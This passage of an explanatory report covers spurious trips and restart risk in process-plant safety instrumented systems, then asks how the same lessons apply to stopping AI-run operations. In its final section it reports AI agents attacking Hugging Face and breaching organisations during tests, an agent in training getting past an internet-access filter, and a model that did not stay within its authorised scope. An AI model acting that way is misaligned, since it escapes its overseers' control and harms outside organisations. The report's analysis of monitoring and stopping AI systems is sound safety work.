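An alternative is to leave r out and show designers the whole range of reasonable compromises. Torres-Echeverria (2009), in *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems*, treated PFDavg, STR and lifecycle cost as separate objectives. Designers can vary the number and type of components, the voting, and the frequency and pattern of proof tests, which gives too many combinations to check by hand. He therefore used genetic algorithms, which generate many designs, keep the better ones, and combine and alter them over many rounds.

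The search drops a design when another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. In the worked example, 2oo3 is better than 1oo1 on both PFDavg and STR, so 1oo1 stays only because it is cheaper. The 1oo2 pair stays because it has the lowest PFDavg of the four designs.

This is a good way to discard bad designs, but choosing among the rest still implies a value for r. An engineer who picks 1oo2 over 2oo3 purely for safety is assuming, in the base case, that fewer than 1 restart in 7,400 ends in a comparable accident. It would be better to write that assumption down so that the people who restart the plant can question it.

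### The Spurious Trip Level

Risknowlogy promotes a rating called the Spurious Trip Level (STL), modelled on the SIL. Each higher level lowers the permitted probability that the function trips without a demand by a factor of ten. A company chooses the level based on what a spurious trip would cost it. In Risknowlogy's example, a trip costing €100,000–500,000 calls for level 1 and one costing €20–50 million calls for level 6. Risknowlogy acknowledges that the standards define no such levels.

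A single number for each function would at least make the spurious trip requirement harder to overlook. But although Risknowlogy calls the STL a safety attribute, its example sets the level by financial cost alone. Two trips that cost the same get the same level, even if one restart is routine and the other is hazardous.

The bands are also too wide to distinguish some important choices. If we take the probabilities as yearly, 1oo1 and 1oo2 in the worked example are both at level 1, although 1oo2 has twice as many spurious trips. The 2oo3 group reaches level 3, and because of common-cause failures, adding more channels would not improve on that much. Level 6 would require less than one spurious trip in a million years.

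On the same reading, the example is also inconsistent about money. It allows an expected loss of up to €50,000 a year at level 1 (a 10% chance of losing €500,000) but no more than €50 a year at level 6. A company might reasonably be more cautious about very large losses, but a thousandfold difference needs justification.

### When only lost production counts

Cenosco's calculator compares the cost of extra hardware with the production it would save, and treats the investment as justified if it returns more than 15%. In its example, a pressure sensor causes a spurious trip once in 100 years. Each trip stops production for four hours at an illustrative $100,000 an hour, so the expected loss is $4,000 a year.

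The example then adds a second sensor with 2oo2 voting and a common-cause share of 4%. This should cut the trips to 0.0004 a year and the loss to $160 a year. Cenosco's page gives 0.004 and $1,600, both ten times too high, so it puts the annual saving at $2,400 instead of $3,840. Four hours is also short for a restart. If the restart took a full day, each trip would cost $2.4 million at the same hourly rate.

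The more serious problem is the loss of protection. In this section's model, going from 1oo1 to 2oo2 causes one additional accident for every 38 spurious trips it avoids. At $400,000 a trip, it saves about $15 million of production per additional accident. The large losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied each cost more than $50 million, without counting deaths and injuries. Cenosco does tell designers to check that the new arrangement still meets the PFDavg target, and says that many choose 2oo3 for this reason. But the check would not necessarily rule out 2oo2. In the worked example, both 1oo1 and 2oo2 are within the SIL 2 band, although 2oo2 fails twice as often.

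Cost and safety mostly favor the same choice between 1oo2 and 2oo3 sensors. At $400,000 a trip, the extra spurious trips of the 1oo2 pair cost about $13,700 a year. The 2oo3 arrangement pays for itself if a third transmitter costs less than that to buy, test and repair. The safety difference between the two is small or uncertain.

### When more spurious trips are the better choice

Valves are the clearest case for accepting more spurious trips, because tolerating both kinds of failure takes four valves. The practical choice is therefore often between one valve and two in series, for which the break-even point is 1 accident in 42 restarts. With the example's failure rates, the second valve adds one spurious trip every 57 years. Even at the highest of the rough estimates above, 1 accident in 1,700 restarts, those extra trips would cause about 10 accidents per million years, while the second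 valve would prevent about 410.

The same holds where demands are frequent or a missed demand would be catastrophic. If the function protects against a release that could kill people outside the site, a plant may sensibly accept spurious trips that would be intolerable on a function that only protects a pump. The plant can also make restarts safer, which reduces the risk from every trip, including the justified ones.

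A new plant may have a further reason to set its trip thresholds low. Willeke (2016), in *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities*, suggests doing so while operators have little experience of a device, then raising the thresholds as they learn how it behaves. This means accepting unnecessary trips while people know least about what the equipment can stand. Willeke was writing about particle accelerators, where he assumes that recovery from a failure takes about two hours. The argument is weaker for a process plant, because the crew of a new unit also has the least practice in restarting it.

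## How do plants avoid spurious trips and make stops and restarts safer?

A plant can have fewer spurious trips, stop more gently when it does trip, and restart more carefully. Preventing spurious trips removes only the needless stops, while gentler stops and safer restarts also reduce the risk after real demands. Any measure that keeps a false signal from stopping the plant may also delay or block a true one.

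The calculations below reuse the illustrative failure rates, yearly tests and one demand in ten years from the earlier worked examples.

### Finding the faulty sensor

When three transmitters measure the same pressure, the logic solver can compare their readings continuously. If one reading differs from the middle one by more than, say, 3% of the range for a minute, an alarm sounds, and technicians can repair the transmitter before it drifts across the setpoint. With only two transmitters, technicians can tell from a difference that one is wrong, but not which one. Some systems act on the middle of three readings. For a trip, this works the same as 2oo3 voting, because the middle reading is above the setpoint only when at least two readings are.

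Comparing the readings also detects some dangerous failures, such as a reading frozen at an old value, but only after the real pressure changes. It can't detect an error that shifts all three readings together, like the faulty pressure correction on the boiler described earlier. If comparison detects 90% of the independent hidden failures in a 2oo3 group and none of the shared ones, PFDavg falls only from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, because common causes already account for most of it.

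### Voting while a sensor is under repair

Designers must decide beforehand how the remaining two transmitters of a 2oo3 group will vote while the third is out for repair. Under 2oo2 voting, a false signal from one transmitter can't stop the plant, but the pair misses about 1 demand in 110, compared with 1 in 3,500 for the full group. Under 1oo2 voting, the pair misses about 1 demand in 4,100, but there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a spurious trip on each day of the repair.

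By the earlier break-even calculation, 1oo2 is the safer fallback unless more than about 1 restart in 40 ends in a comparable accident. All the rough estimates for process plants were far below that. A longer repair makes either choice riskier but doesn't move the break-even point, because both risks grow with each day. If a spare part takes a month to arrive, the chance of a spurious trip under 1oo2 rises to about 1 in 350.

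### Delays and filters

Some false signals, such as those from electrical noise or liquid splashing against a level sensor, last only a moment. A short delay removes many of them by requiring the signal to persist for a few seconds before the function acts. A filter does much the same by averaging the reading over time. Neither helps with a drifted transmitter or a burned-out solenoid coil.

The process limits how long a trip can be delayed. Engineers call the time between the start of a demand and the accident, if nothing intervenes, the process safety time. If a vessel trips at 20 bar, must not exceed 26 bar, and can gain at most 0.2 bar a second, there are 30 seconds left after the pressure reaches the setpoint. A common rule of thumb is to use no more than half of the available time, here 15 seconds. If the transmitter and logic solver need one second and the valve takes eight seconds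 to close, the designer can add a delay of up to six seconds. If the valve slows to 12 seconds as it ages, the maximum delay falls to two seconds.

A filter also takes time from the same allowance. The output of a simple filter with a five-second time constant lags a steady rise by about five seconds. The PFDavg formulas don't include this delay, because in them a function that acts too late still counts as working. Designers therefore have to check the timing separately, and technicians have to test both whether the valve closes and how fast.

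### Moving a valve partway

A full test of a shutdown valve stops the flow, so many plants do it only during a planned shutdown. In a partial-stroke test, the valve closes by perhaps 10–20% and opens again while the plant runs. This shows that it isn't stuck. If the partial test finds a share θ of the hidden dangerous failures and takes place at intervals of τp, then:

PFDavg ≈ θλτp/2 + (1−θ)λτ/2

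Assuming θ is 60%, monthly partial tests lower a single valve's PFDavg from 0.0044 to 0.0020. With these tests, the plant could instead do the full test every two years rather than every year. PFDavg would then be 0.0037, still below the original 0.0044, and the plant would avoid a stop.

A partial test can't show whether the valve seals when fully closed. The worn slide valves at Torrance and Superior and the leaking steam valves at First Chemical might all have passed one. The test can also accidentally close the valve completely. If that happens once in 1,000 tests, monthly testing adds about 50 restarts for each accident it prevents. Testing every three months gives about 80% of the benefit with a third of the tests, and adds about 20 restarts per accident prevented.

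Partial tests are also not a substitute for a second valve in series. A single valve with monthly partial tests fails on demand about eight times as often as a pair of valves without partial tests.

The case for all these measures rests mainly on such calculations. A plant could compare its trip records before and after a change, but if spurious trips fell from seven a year to three or four, it would need about four years of records from each period to be reasonably confident that the drop wasn't due to luck.

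### A shutdown in stages

Plants can limit the harm of a false signal by matching how much they shut down to how serious the hazard is. Gas plants and offshore platforms often have graded shutdown levels, in which each level also triggers the less drastic actions below it. The table shows a simplified, invented example for a gas plant where a separator removes liquid from the gas before a compressor raises the gas pressure.

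| Stage | Trigger | Action | Consequence of a false signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Separator 70% full | Operator investigates | A distraction |
| Load reduction | 75% full | Control system halves the inflow | Lost production |
| Unit shutdown | 85% full | SIS closes the inlet and stops the compressor | Restart of one unit |
| Emergency shutdown | Two gas detectors | SIS isolates every section and cuts power to possible ignition sources | Restart of the site |
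| Depressurisation | Confirmed fire | Blowdown valves release the gas to the flare | Restart from empty, cold equipment |

Suppose the valve that drains liquid from the separator sticks. The alarm sounds when the liquid level reaches 70%, but the operator can't free the valve. At 75% the control system halves the inflow, which slows the rise but doesn't stop it. At 85% the unit shuts down, because liquid carried into the compressor could wreck it. The separator is still full and under pressure, so operators could repair the valve, drain the excess and restart within hours.

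Now suppose the sudden stop opens a leak at a pipe joint. One gas detector raises an alarm. When a second detector confirms the leak, the emergency shutdown closes the valves between sections, so only one section's gas can feed the leak. If the gas ignites, the blowdown valves open. The outflow is roughly proportional to the pressure, so the pressure falls by the same fraction in each interval. If the pressure halves every 15 minutes, it falls from 70 bar to 7 bar in about 50 minutes.

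Depressurisation protects vessels that a fire could weaken until they burst, but the expanding gas cools the steel, which may become brittle, and the flare has to handle the flow from every section that opens. A false signal that triggers depressurisation therefore does far more harm than one that shuts down a single unit, and designers ask for stronger confirmation before the system acts on it.

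That confirmation prevents most spurious stops but reduces protection. If a site has ten gas detectors and each gives a false signal once in 20 years, shutting down on any single signal would stop the site every two years. Requiring two signals would nearly eliminate these stops, apart from those with a shared cause. But gas detectors stand in different places, so a small leak may reach only one of them, whereas all three transmitters in a 2oo3 pressure measurement should detect the same hazard. A signal from a single gas detector should therefore still trigger a prompt response, and operators need a button that takes the plant straight to the highest level.

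### Less load, or a standby state

The load reduction in the example avoids a restart. It works where running more slowly lessens the hazard, for instance when one of two cooling pumps has failed, but not for a furnace with too little flow through its tubes, since cutting the feed would make overheating more likely. The ordinary control system usually reduces the load, so the trip has to remain in place as a backup. Operators also need a point at which they stop trying to keep the plant running and shut it down, as the long upset at Milford Haven showed.

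A unit on standby is between running and stopped: it stays warm or under pressure without making product. CCPS's 2021 guideline treats an emergency shutdown to the normal idle state separately from one to "a different, safe state". Standby can spare a unit a full restart, but it is safe only under certain conditions. Crews need to know which quantities they must control to keep the unit safe, such as a minimum steam flow, and have instruments and alarms that cover them. They also need to confirm that the valves they rely on seal, and have a rule for what to do if steam, power or cooling fails. They must not open equipment if doing so would weaken a barrier, as it did at Torrance.

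Standby needs a time limit as well. Laboratory estimates for First Chemical indicate that about 20 degrees of extra heat cut the safe time from weeks to roughly a day, so a time limit is reliable only if the temperature is also limited.

A long standby can be more dangerous than shutting down and restarting, even where no chemical decomposes. Suppose that standby, like transient operation in general, carries nine times the normal hourly risk. By the earlier, very rough estimates for a one-day restart, standby would stop being the safer choice after one to three days, and the unit at Torrance had been in standby for six days.

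### Procedures for each kind of restart

US law requires a written procedure for restarts. OSHA's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(f), reproduced in DOE's *Operating Procedures* (2004), requires procedures to cover seven phases: initial start-up, normal operation, temporary operation, emergency shutdown, emergency operation, normal shutdown, and start-up after a turnaround or an emergency shutdown. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose rules address accidents that could harm the surrounding community, has the same list in eCFR's *§ 68.69 Operating procedures*. For processes under less strict regulation, eCFR's *§ 68.52 Operating procedures* requires steps for start-up after a "normal or emergency shutdown".

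None of the lists mentions spurious trips, and the main one puts restarts after a turnaround and after an emergency shutdown under a single item. A single procedure for both would miss important differences. After a turnaround the equipment is usually empty and cold, and crews have opened much of it, whereas after a trip it may be hot and full, with its contents partly reacted. A restart procedure for a trip should begin by establishing what caused the trip and what state the plant is in.

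*Be Smart*, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' advice for plants reopening after COVID-19 restrictions, recommends that crews record the plant "as found", including valve positions and where chemicals are, and compare it with the state that the old start-up plan assumes. They should then revise the plan and set hold points, where they must confirm that supporting systems are ready before they continue. The advice was for plants that had stood idle for weeks, but the crew at Longford also needed a hold point after four hours, to check the metal temperature.

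Plants need specific guidance for dealing with trouble during a restart. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) describes a 2014 accident at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. After a shutdown on 10 November, solids blocked a pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, a toxic liquid. Staff spent several days looking for the blockage, loosened it with hot water on the outside of the pipe, and opened valves to a vent system to relieve the pressure. The vent system had drains that opened inside a building. On 15 November, about 11 tonnes of the liquid escaped, and four employees died. A 2011 hazard study had identified the solids as a hazard but recommended no action, and nobody reviewed the use of hot water and open valves as a change to the process.

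In *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (Chemical Processing, 2024), Trish Kerin, director of the Safety Centre at the Institution of Chemical Engineers, argues that a start-up procedure may not cover such situations. She recommends adding a troubleshooting guide written with the operators who will use it.

### Checks before the restart

A pre-startup safety review confirms that equipment matches its design and that procedures are ready before hazardous material enters. US rules require a review for new plants and significant modifications, but normally not for a restart after a spurious trip. A short version would still make sense after a trip, especially if technicians worked on the plant while it was down.

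Kerin describes walking through a gas plant where she was the safety manager, shortly before the final review for its restart. She noticed a flange without a gasket, the seal between two sections of pipe. The crew then checked every flange opened during the shutdown and found nine or ten without gaskets. She warns that if teams review only their own work, each can assume that another has covered what is missing, so somebody has to check the whole plant at the end.

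A checklist alone is less effective. When Williams installed the valves that later trapped propane at Geismar, staff completed a review checklist, but according to EPA some questions were incomplete and others had wrong answers. As part of the review, staff should also clear people from the area. At Kuraray's plant in Pasadena, Texas, 266 people were on site in May 2018 when ethylene escaped and caught fire during preparations for start-up, and 21 of them went to hospital.

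### Practice and automation

A plant with few trips gives its operators little practice in restarting. If five crews share a site with seven spurious trips a year, each crew handles one or two a year. If better voting cuts the rate to 0.18 a year, each crew handles one about every 28 years. Clarke recommends testing operators every year on start-up, hot restart, shutdown and loss of utilities, ideally with a simulator for control-panel operators. Drills should take each operator through every main emergency at least once in three years. He gives no figures on how much this reduces accidents. Simulators also have to include instruments that give false readings, as the level transmitter did at Texas City.

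Some plants automate parts of the start-up. A program carries out the steps in order and checks a condition before each one, such as confirming that the outlet is open before opening the feed. It can also remove a start-up override as soon as the flow is normal, so nobody has to remember to. At Phillips 66's Wood River refinery in 2019, operators opened the wrong valve during a start-up and sent hydrocarbons into a heat exchanger that they should have bypassed. About 23 tonnes escaped and burned. An automated check of valve positions might have caught the mistake if the valve had a position sensor.

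Automation works best from a known starting point, and a trip in the middle of a sequence may not leave the plant at one. If one bad sensor or an undersized heater holds up the program, operators have the same reason to bypass it as they had at Bayer.

### Reviewing a procedure step by step

In Chemical Processing, Ostrowski and Keim of ExxonMobil describe a method for examining procedures, whereas ordinary HAZOPs examine equipment, mostly in steady running. The team first picks the tasks that could cause a serious release, using past incidents, employees' concerns and unwritten practices. It should preferably include two operators from different shifts, because they know how crews really do the work.

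The team divides each procedure into sequences of related steps and asks whether an error in each sequence could have serious consequences. Where it could, the team asks the same of each step and examines the risky ones using 20 guide words. "Who" prompts the team to ask how many people a step needs and whether the field and the control room both know their parts. "What" helps it find missing steps, such as purging a flare line with nitrogen before use. "When" covers order and timing, for example if one crew is still preparing the flare line while another is already pressurising equipment. "How long" covers steps that must last a certain time, such as purging. The team corrects simple faults in the text immediately and records the rest for follow-up, which may require new equipment. It also spends two to four hours walking through the unit to check things like labels and access to valves.

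By late 2008 ExxonMobil had analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 of these studies, or about 44 per study. The findings are good evidence that its procedures had gaps, but they don't show that the studies prevented accidents, because a finding can be anything from a reworded warning to a missing safeguard, and the article compares no accident rates. Two ExxonMobil employees wrote the article.

In 2010 the article reported that more than 90% of ExxonMobil's manufacturing sites had completed a first round of reviews, yet in 2015 the company's Torrance refinery had no operating procedure for its standby state. A review that starts from written procedures can easily miss a state that has none. In Clarke's version, the team uses the ordinary HAZOP to list all the critical transient tasks, then writes any missing procedures. ExxonMobil schedules the study after a unit's second ordinary HAZOP cycle,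 when those studies find less. With the five-year cycle that US rules allow, a new unit could wait about ten years unless a turnaround prompts a study sooner.

### Stopping when unsure

Clarke also advises companies not to penalise operators who shut a unit down because the situation has become too ambiguous. AIChE suggests appointing someone to watch the start-up and giving them the authority to stop it.

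The break-even model supports this advice. On safety grounds, an operator should stop if carrying on is more likely to end in an accident than stopping and restarting. The highest rough estimate of the chance of an accident during a restart was 1 in 1,700, so an operator who sees even a 1% chance of disaster should stop, although 99 of 100 such stops would look unnecessary afterwards. A company that judges operators by whether a stop proved necessary will discourage stops that it needs. The advice assumes that the operator has a safe way to stop, which is another reason to work out the stages and standby states in advance.

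EPA made part of this a legal requirement in 2024. For its most strictly regulated processes, the rule requires owners to let a qualified operator shut down a unit, following the operating procedures, if a catastrophic release is possible, and it allows other knowledgeable employees to recommend a shutdown. In February, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to delete this "stop work authority". The agency argues that existing rules on procedures, training and maintenance already cover this, and that the provision confuses companies and has no demonstrable safety benefit.

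The argument about duplication is partly right, since EPA said in 2024 that it was creating no new authority. But existing procedures assign shutdown duties for conditions that someone foresaw, and Clarke is concerned with situations that nobody can yet explain. The 2024 text doesn't clearly cover such situations either, because it ties the shutdown to the same procedures.

The change was still a proposal on 7 August 2026, according to *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says several duties the proposal would alter are otherwise due to begin in May 2027. The proposal's 14 subjects do not include operating procedures, so the requirement for a written restart procedure would remain.

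OSHA's version is also unlikely to change soon. The agency had been revising its process safety rule, but J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that OSHA moved the project to its long-term list in September 2025. The law firm Orr & Reno still lists it there in 2026, among projects on which OSHA expects to take no new action within 12 months.

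## How far do these lessons hold for emergency stops of AI-run operations?

When AI controls a process plant, most of the lessons carry over, because the plant can keep its separate SIS and go back to its ordinary controls. They carry over less well to driverless cars, AI agents and the training of new models. Many of these have no independent trip, and nobody has measured how often their stops fail or happen needlessly.

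### An AI at the valves

The best-documented plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials took over the business from JSR in 2022. The column separates substances with similar boiling points, uses as much waste heat as possible, and is sensitive to the weather. Conventional automatic control could not adjust two of its valves well enough, so operators set them by hand.

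Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system, trained an AI for the job by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from scores for the results. It practised on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its choices against live data and past records, including periods when something had gone wrong. At first, operators typed its suggested valve settings into the control system. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI then ran the valves directly for 35 days. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it after nearly a year of operation, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

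All of this comes from the supplier and its customer. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff put the AI's reliability at 100%, but a year of trouble-free running can't establish that. A controller that failed three times a year on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through a year without a failure. IEC 61511 does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the AI meets even that standard, from experience alone, would take about 34 years without a failure.

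### What takes over

The column keeps running when the AI is disconnected. The staff told Yokogawa that if things go wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal operation of the distributed control system, which handles the plant's everyday control. A needless disconnection uses some extra steam and takes some of the operators' attention, but nobody has to restart the column, so operators have good reason to disconnect the AI at the first serious doubt.

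The fallback is less reliable than it sounds, because "normal operation" for these two valves meant a person setting them by hand. That person has to know the column's current state and still have the skill. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, cites the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems when explaining the AI's value. The plant could come to depend on the AI just as the people able to replace it leave. Regular periods of manual operation would help, for the same reason that drills help with restarts.

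Operators also need to know who may disconnect the AI. During the 35-day test, several operators phoned one of the staff to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff describe this as early nervousness that wore off. The calls also suggest that the operators had no firm rule letting them decide for themselves. A crew that has to phone for permission may lose the minutes in which disconnecting the AI would have helped.

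The accounts differ on what happened to the AI after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement states that the same model could stay in use even after changes to the plant, while the later account has a new version starting up in April 2022, after scheduled maintenance. They may describe different shutdowns. Either way, a controller trained on a simulation of the old plant needs to be checked against the modified plant before a restart. The published results cover only production, so they don't show how the AI would perform during start-up, when the accident counts suggest the risk is highest.

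### Why the trip stays separate

The Yokkaichi plant kept its existing interlocks, and its control system works alongside the separate emergency shutdown and fire and gas systems. If the AI also controlled trips, one mistake could both create the need for a trip and prevent it. A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own transmitter and a fixed setpoint, so it can respond to a high level regardless of why the AI let the level rise.

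How well the AI controls the plant still affects safety. If poor control raised the number of real demands from one in ten years to one a year, accidents from missed demands could increase up to tenfold with no change to the SIS. The plant would also trip and restart more often. Better control would reduce both. Staff at Yokkaichi report that the AI keeps within 5% of the target level. The number of high-level alarms and trips before and after the switch to AI control would be a better measure of safety than the saving in steam.

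A larger installation follows the same plan. Yokogawa (2025) describes several AI agents that jointly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where an amine solution takes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The company introduced the agents in three phases. Early results show 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less power use, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact. Falling back may be harder here than at Yokkaichi because, if operators disconnect one agent, the others have to work with a person or a conventional controller in its place. Engineers need to have tested that combination.

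This kind of control is becoming an ordinary product. On 17 November 2026 Yokogawa announced CENTUM R7.02, a new release of its control system "with AI Control and AI Estimation". Sales start on 19 November, according to its Japanese announcement. Other companies use AI to advise operators. At Evonik's plants in Marl and Antwerp, models recommend operating conditions and operators review them before changing anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. If the AI stopped there, operators would lose only its advice, although Evonik is also working on sending the models' results straight to the control system.

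### What the guidance asks for

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency, CISA. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also advise limiting active control by AI "without a human in the loop", partly because AI may respond too slowly. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

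Yokkaichi fits the first recommendation but may not fit the second. Yokogawa reports that people had to do little more than monitor the AI. Monitoring counts as being in the loop only if an operator can notice a wrong valve movement and correct it in time. That is plausible on a slow column with a separate trip, but much less so on equipment that can reach a dangerous state in seconds.

CISA and its partners warn of both kinds of failure. Staff who rely on AI may miss critical information that it has missed, and false alarms from AI may cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents. They also link hard-to-explain model decisions to longer recovery times, which matters for restarts because a crew should know what caused a stop before starting again. But the guidance is less exact about false alarms than the process industry is about trips. Its worked example, an AI that predicts generator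 failures, calls for 25% less downtime and caps the use of network bandwidth at 80%. It calls for erroneous alarms to be "rare" and to give operators enough context to act on, but it does not call for a maximum rate, whereas IEC 61511 does for spurious trips.

Functional-safety standards are slowly starting to cover AI. Part 3 of the current IEC 61508 lists AI fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI by its relation to the safety function: AI may be part of the function, help engineers develop it, stand outside but still affect it, or be separated well enough to have no effect. It also sorts AI by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology fully, only with extra methods, or not at all. The Yokkaichi controller is outside the safety function, but bad control can create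 demands on that function, so it would be hard to argue that the controller has no effect. A technical report contains no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### Stops outside the plant

The same vocabulary can describe other AI systems, though some of the terms fit loosely.

| Term | Process plant | Driverless taxi | AI agent, in use or in training |
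| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | Pressure above the setpoint | A hazard the software can't handle | The agent goes beyond its authorised task |
| Missed stop | The valve stays open | The car drives on | The agent keeps working |
| Spurious stop | A trip on a false reading | The car waits at a junction it could cross | A pause after a false alarm |
| Safe state | Usually, feed closed and pressure under control | Parked out of traffic | No activity, no open access and no half-made changes |
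| Restart | Bringing the unit back to steady running | Returning to service | Resuming, perhaps from a saved copy |

European law already uses the term "safe state". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including that the people in charge can use a stop button, or something similar, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity, and the later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

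The EU AI Act does not define "safe state", whereas IEC 61511 requires designers to specify one for each safety function. Article 14 also sets no limit on needless stops. A stop button works only if someone notices the problem and presses it. It is equivalent to a plant's manual shutdown button, which supplements the automatic trip but doesn't replace it.

### Waymo in the dark

A stop that is safe for one machine may not be safe when hundreds stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic.

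Waymo explained why three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

A queue like this builds up quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. At ten requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and a car joining the queue after ten minutes waits five minutes. The confirmation step then causes stops itself, even though the staff are working as fast as before. This resembles an alarm flood. The blackout was a common-cause failure that affected a large part of the fleet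 at once.

Most of these waits were probably spurious, since a human driver would have treated the junction as a four-way stop and gone on. They could still cause harm, because a car stopped in a lane is safe only while nobody needs the lane. Waymo then made a better stop by suspending the service, having cars pull over and park, and bringing them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day. The company also decided to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce spurious stops, but it also removes some of the checks that would catch a car about to make a mistake.

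### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 two leading AI developers stopped parts of their work after real incidents, but both cases were missed stops because the developers acted too late. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, with some of the breaches dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

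The companies then stopped some activities and left others running, much as a plant with graded shutdown levels would. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported pausing reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported halting external cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

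OpenAI had to stop again within a month of restarting. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributes the pause to this incident, but the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

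OpenAI's agents had already broken out in July, before any of these pauses, and one sequence of events can't show that restarting raised the risk, so this shouldn't be read as a restart accident. The pauses are better compared with the hold points in a plant's restart procedure. The August pause was for two weeks, whereas in September OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Setting a condition is better than setting a length, provided that somebody can check whether the condition has been met. But OpenAI's confidence is much harder to check than the temperature of a heat exchanger, and OpenAI itself decides when it is confident enough.

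None of these pauses is known to have been spurious, so they provide no evidence of how often a developer would stop operations unnecessarily or what the consequences would be.

### Letting AI modules vote

If one AI can't be trusted to decide when to stop, several could vote. deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose this in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, borrowing from distributed computing. A component with a "Byzantine" fault behaves arbitrarily and may give different answers to different partners. A group that reaches agreement by exchanging messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f such components. Tolerating one faulty module therefore requires four modules, and at least three must agree before the system acts. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those isn't faulty, so the modules can't approve two contradictory decisions.

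Ordinary 2oo3 voting needs only three channels because a central voter receives every signal. Without this trusted voter, the system needs a fourth module and several rounds of messages. The paper applies its own rule inconsistently. For five modules with one fault, it gives both three and four as the number that must agree, but only four is safe, because two groups of three might have only the faulty module in common. One of its examples, an AI assistant whose answers are cross-checked, has three modules, one fewer than the formula requires.

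What the modules vote on matters as much as how many there are. If three of four must approve each action and the system otherwise stops, two objections are enough to stop it, which is 2oo4 voting. If three must vote to stop, it is 3oo4, which tolerates more false alarms but fewer missed hazards. Requiring a quorum before acting, which deVadoss and Artzt argue is the cautious choice, is cautious only where doing nothing is safe. In their example, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on, which is dangerous if the one module is right.

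The most serious weakness is that modules can fail together from a common cause. If each of three modules misses 1 hazard in 100 and they fail independently, 2oo3 voting misses about 1 in 3,300. If 30% of the misses affect all three modules, it misses about 1 in 320, which is only about three times better than a single module. deVadoss and Artzt concede that identical modules may all make the same mistake and that modules with the same flawed objective could agree on a bad decision. They propose diversity in design, training data and suppliers, but offer no experiment to show how much this helps.

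Experiments give reason to doubt that separately developed programs and AI models fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

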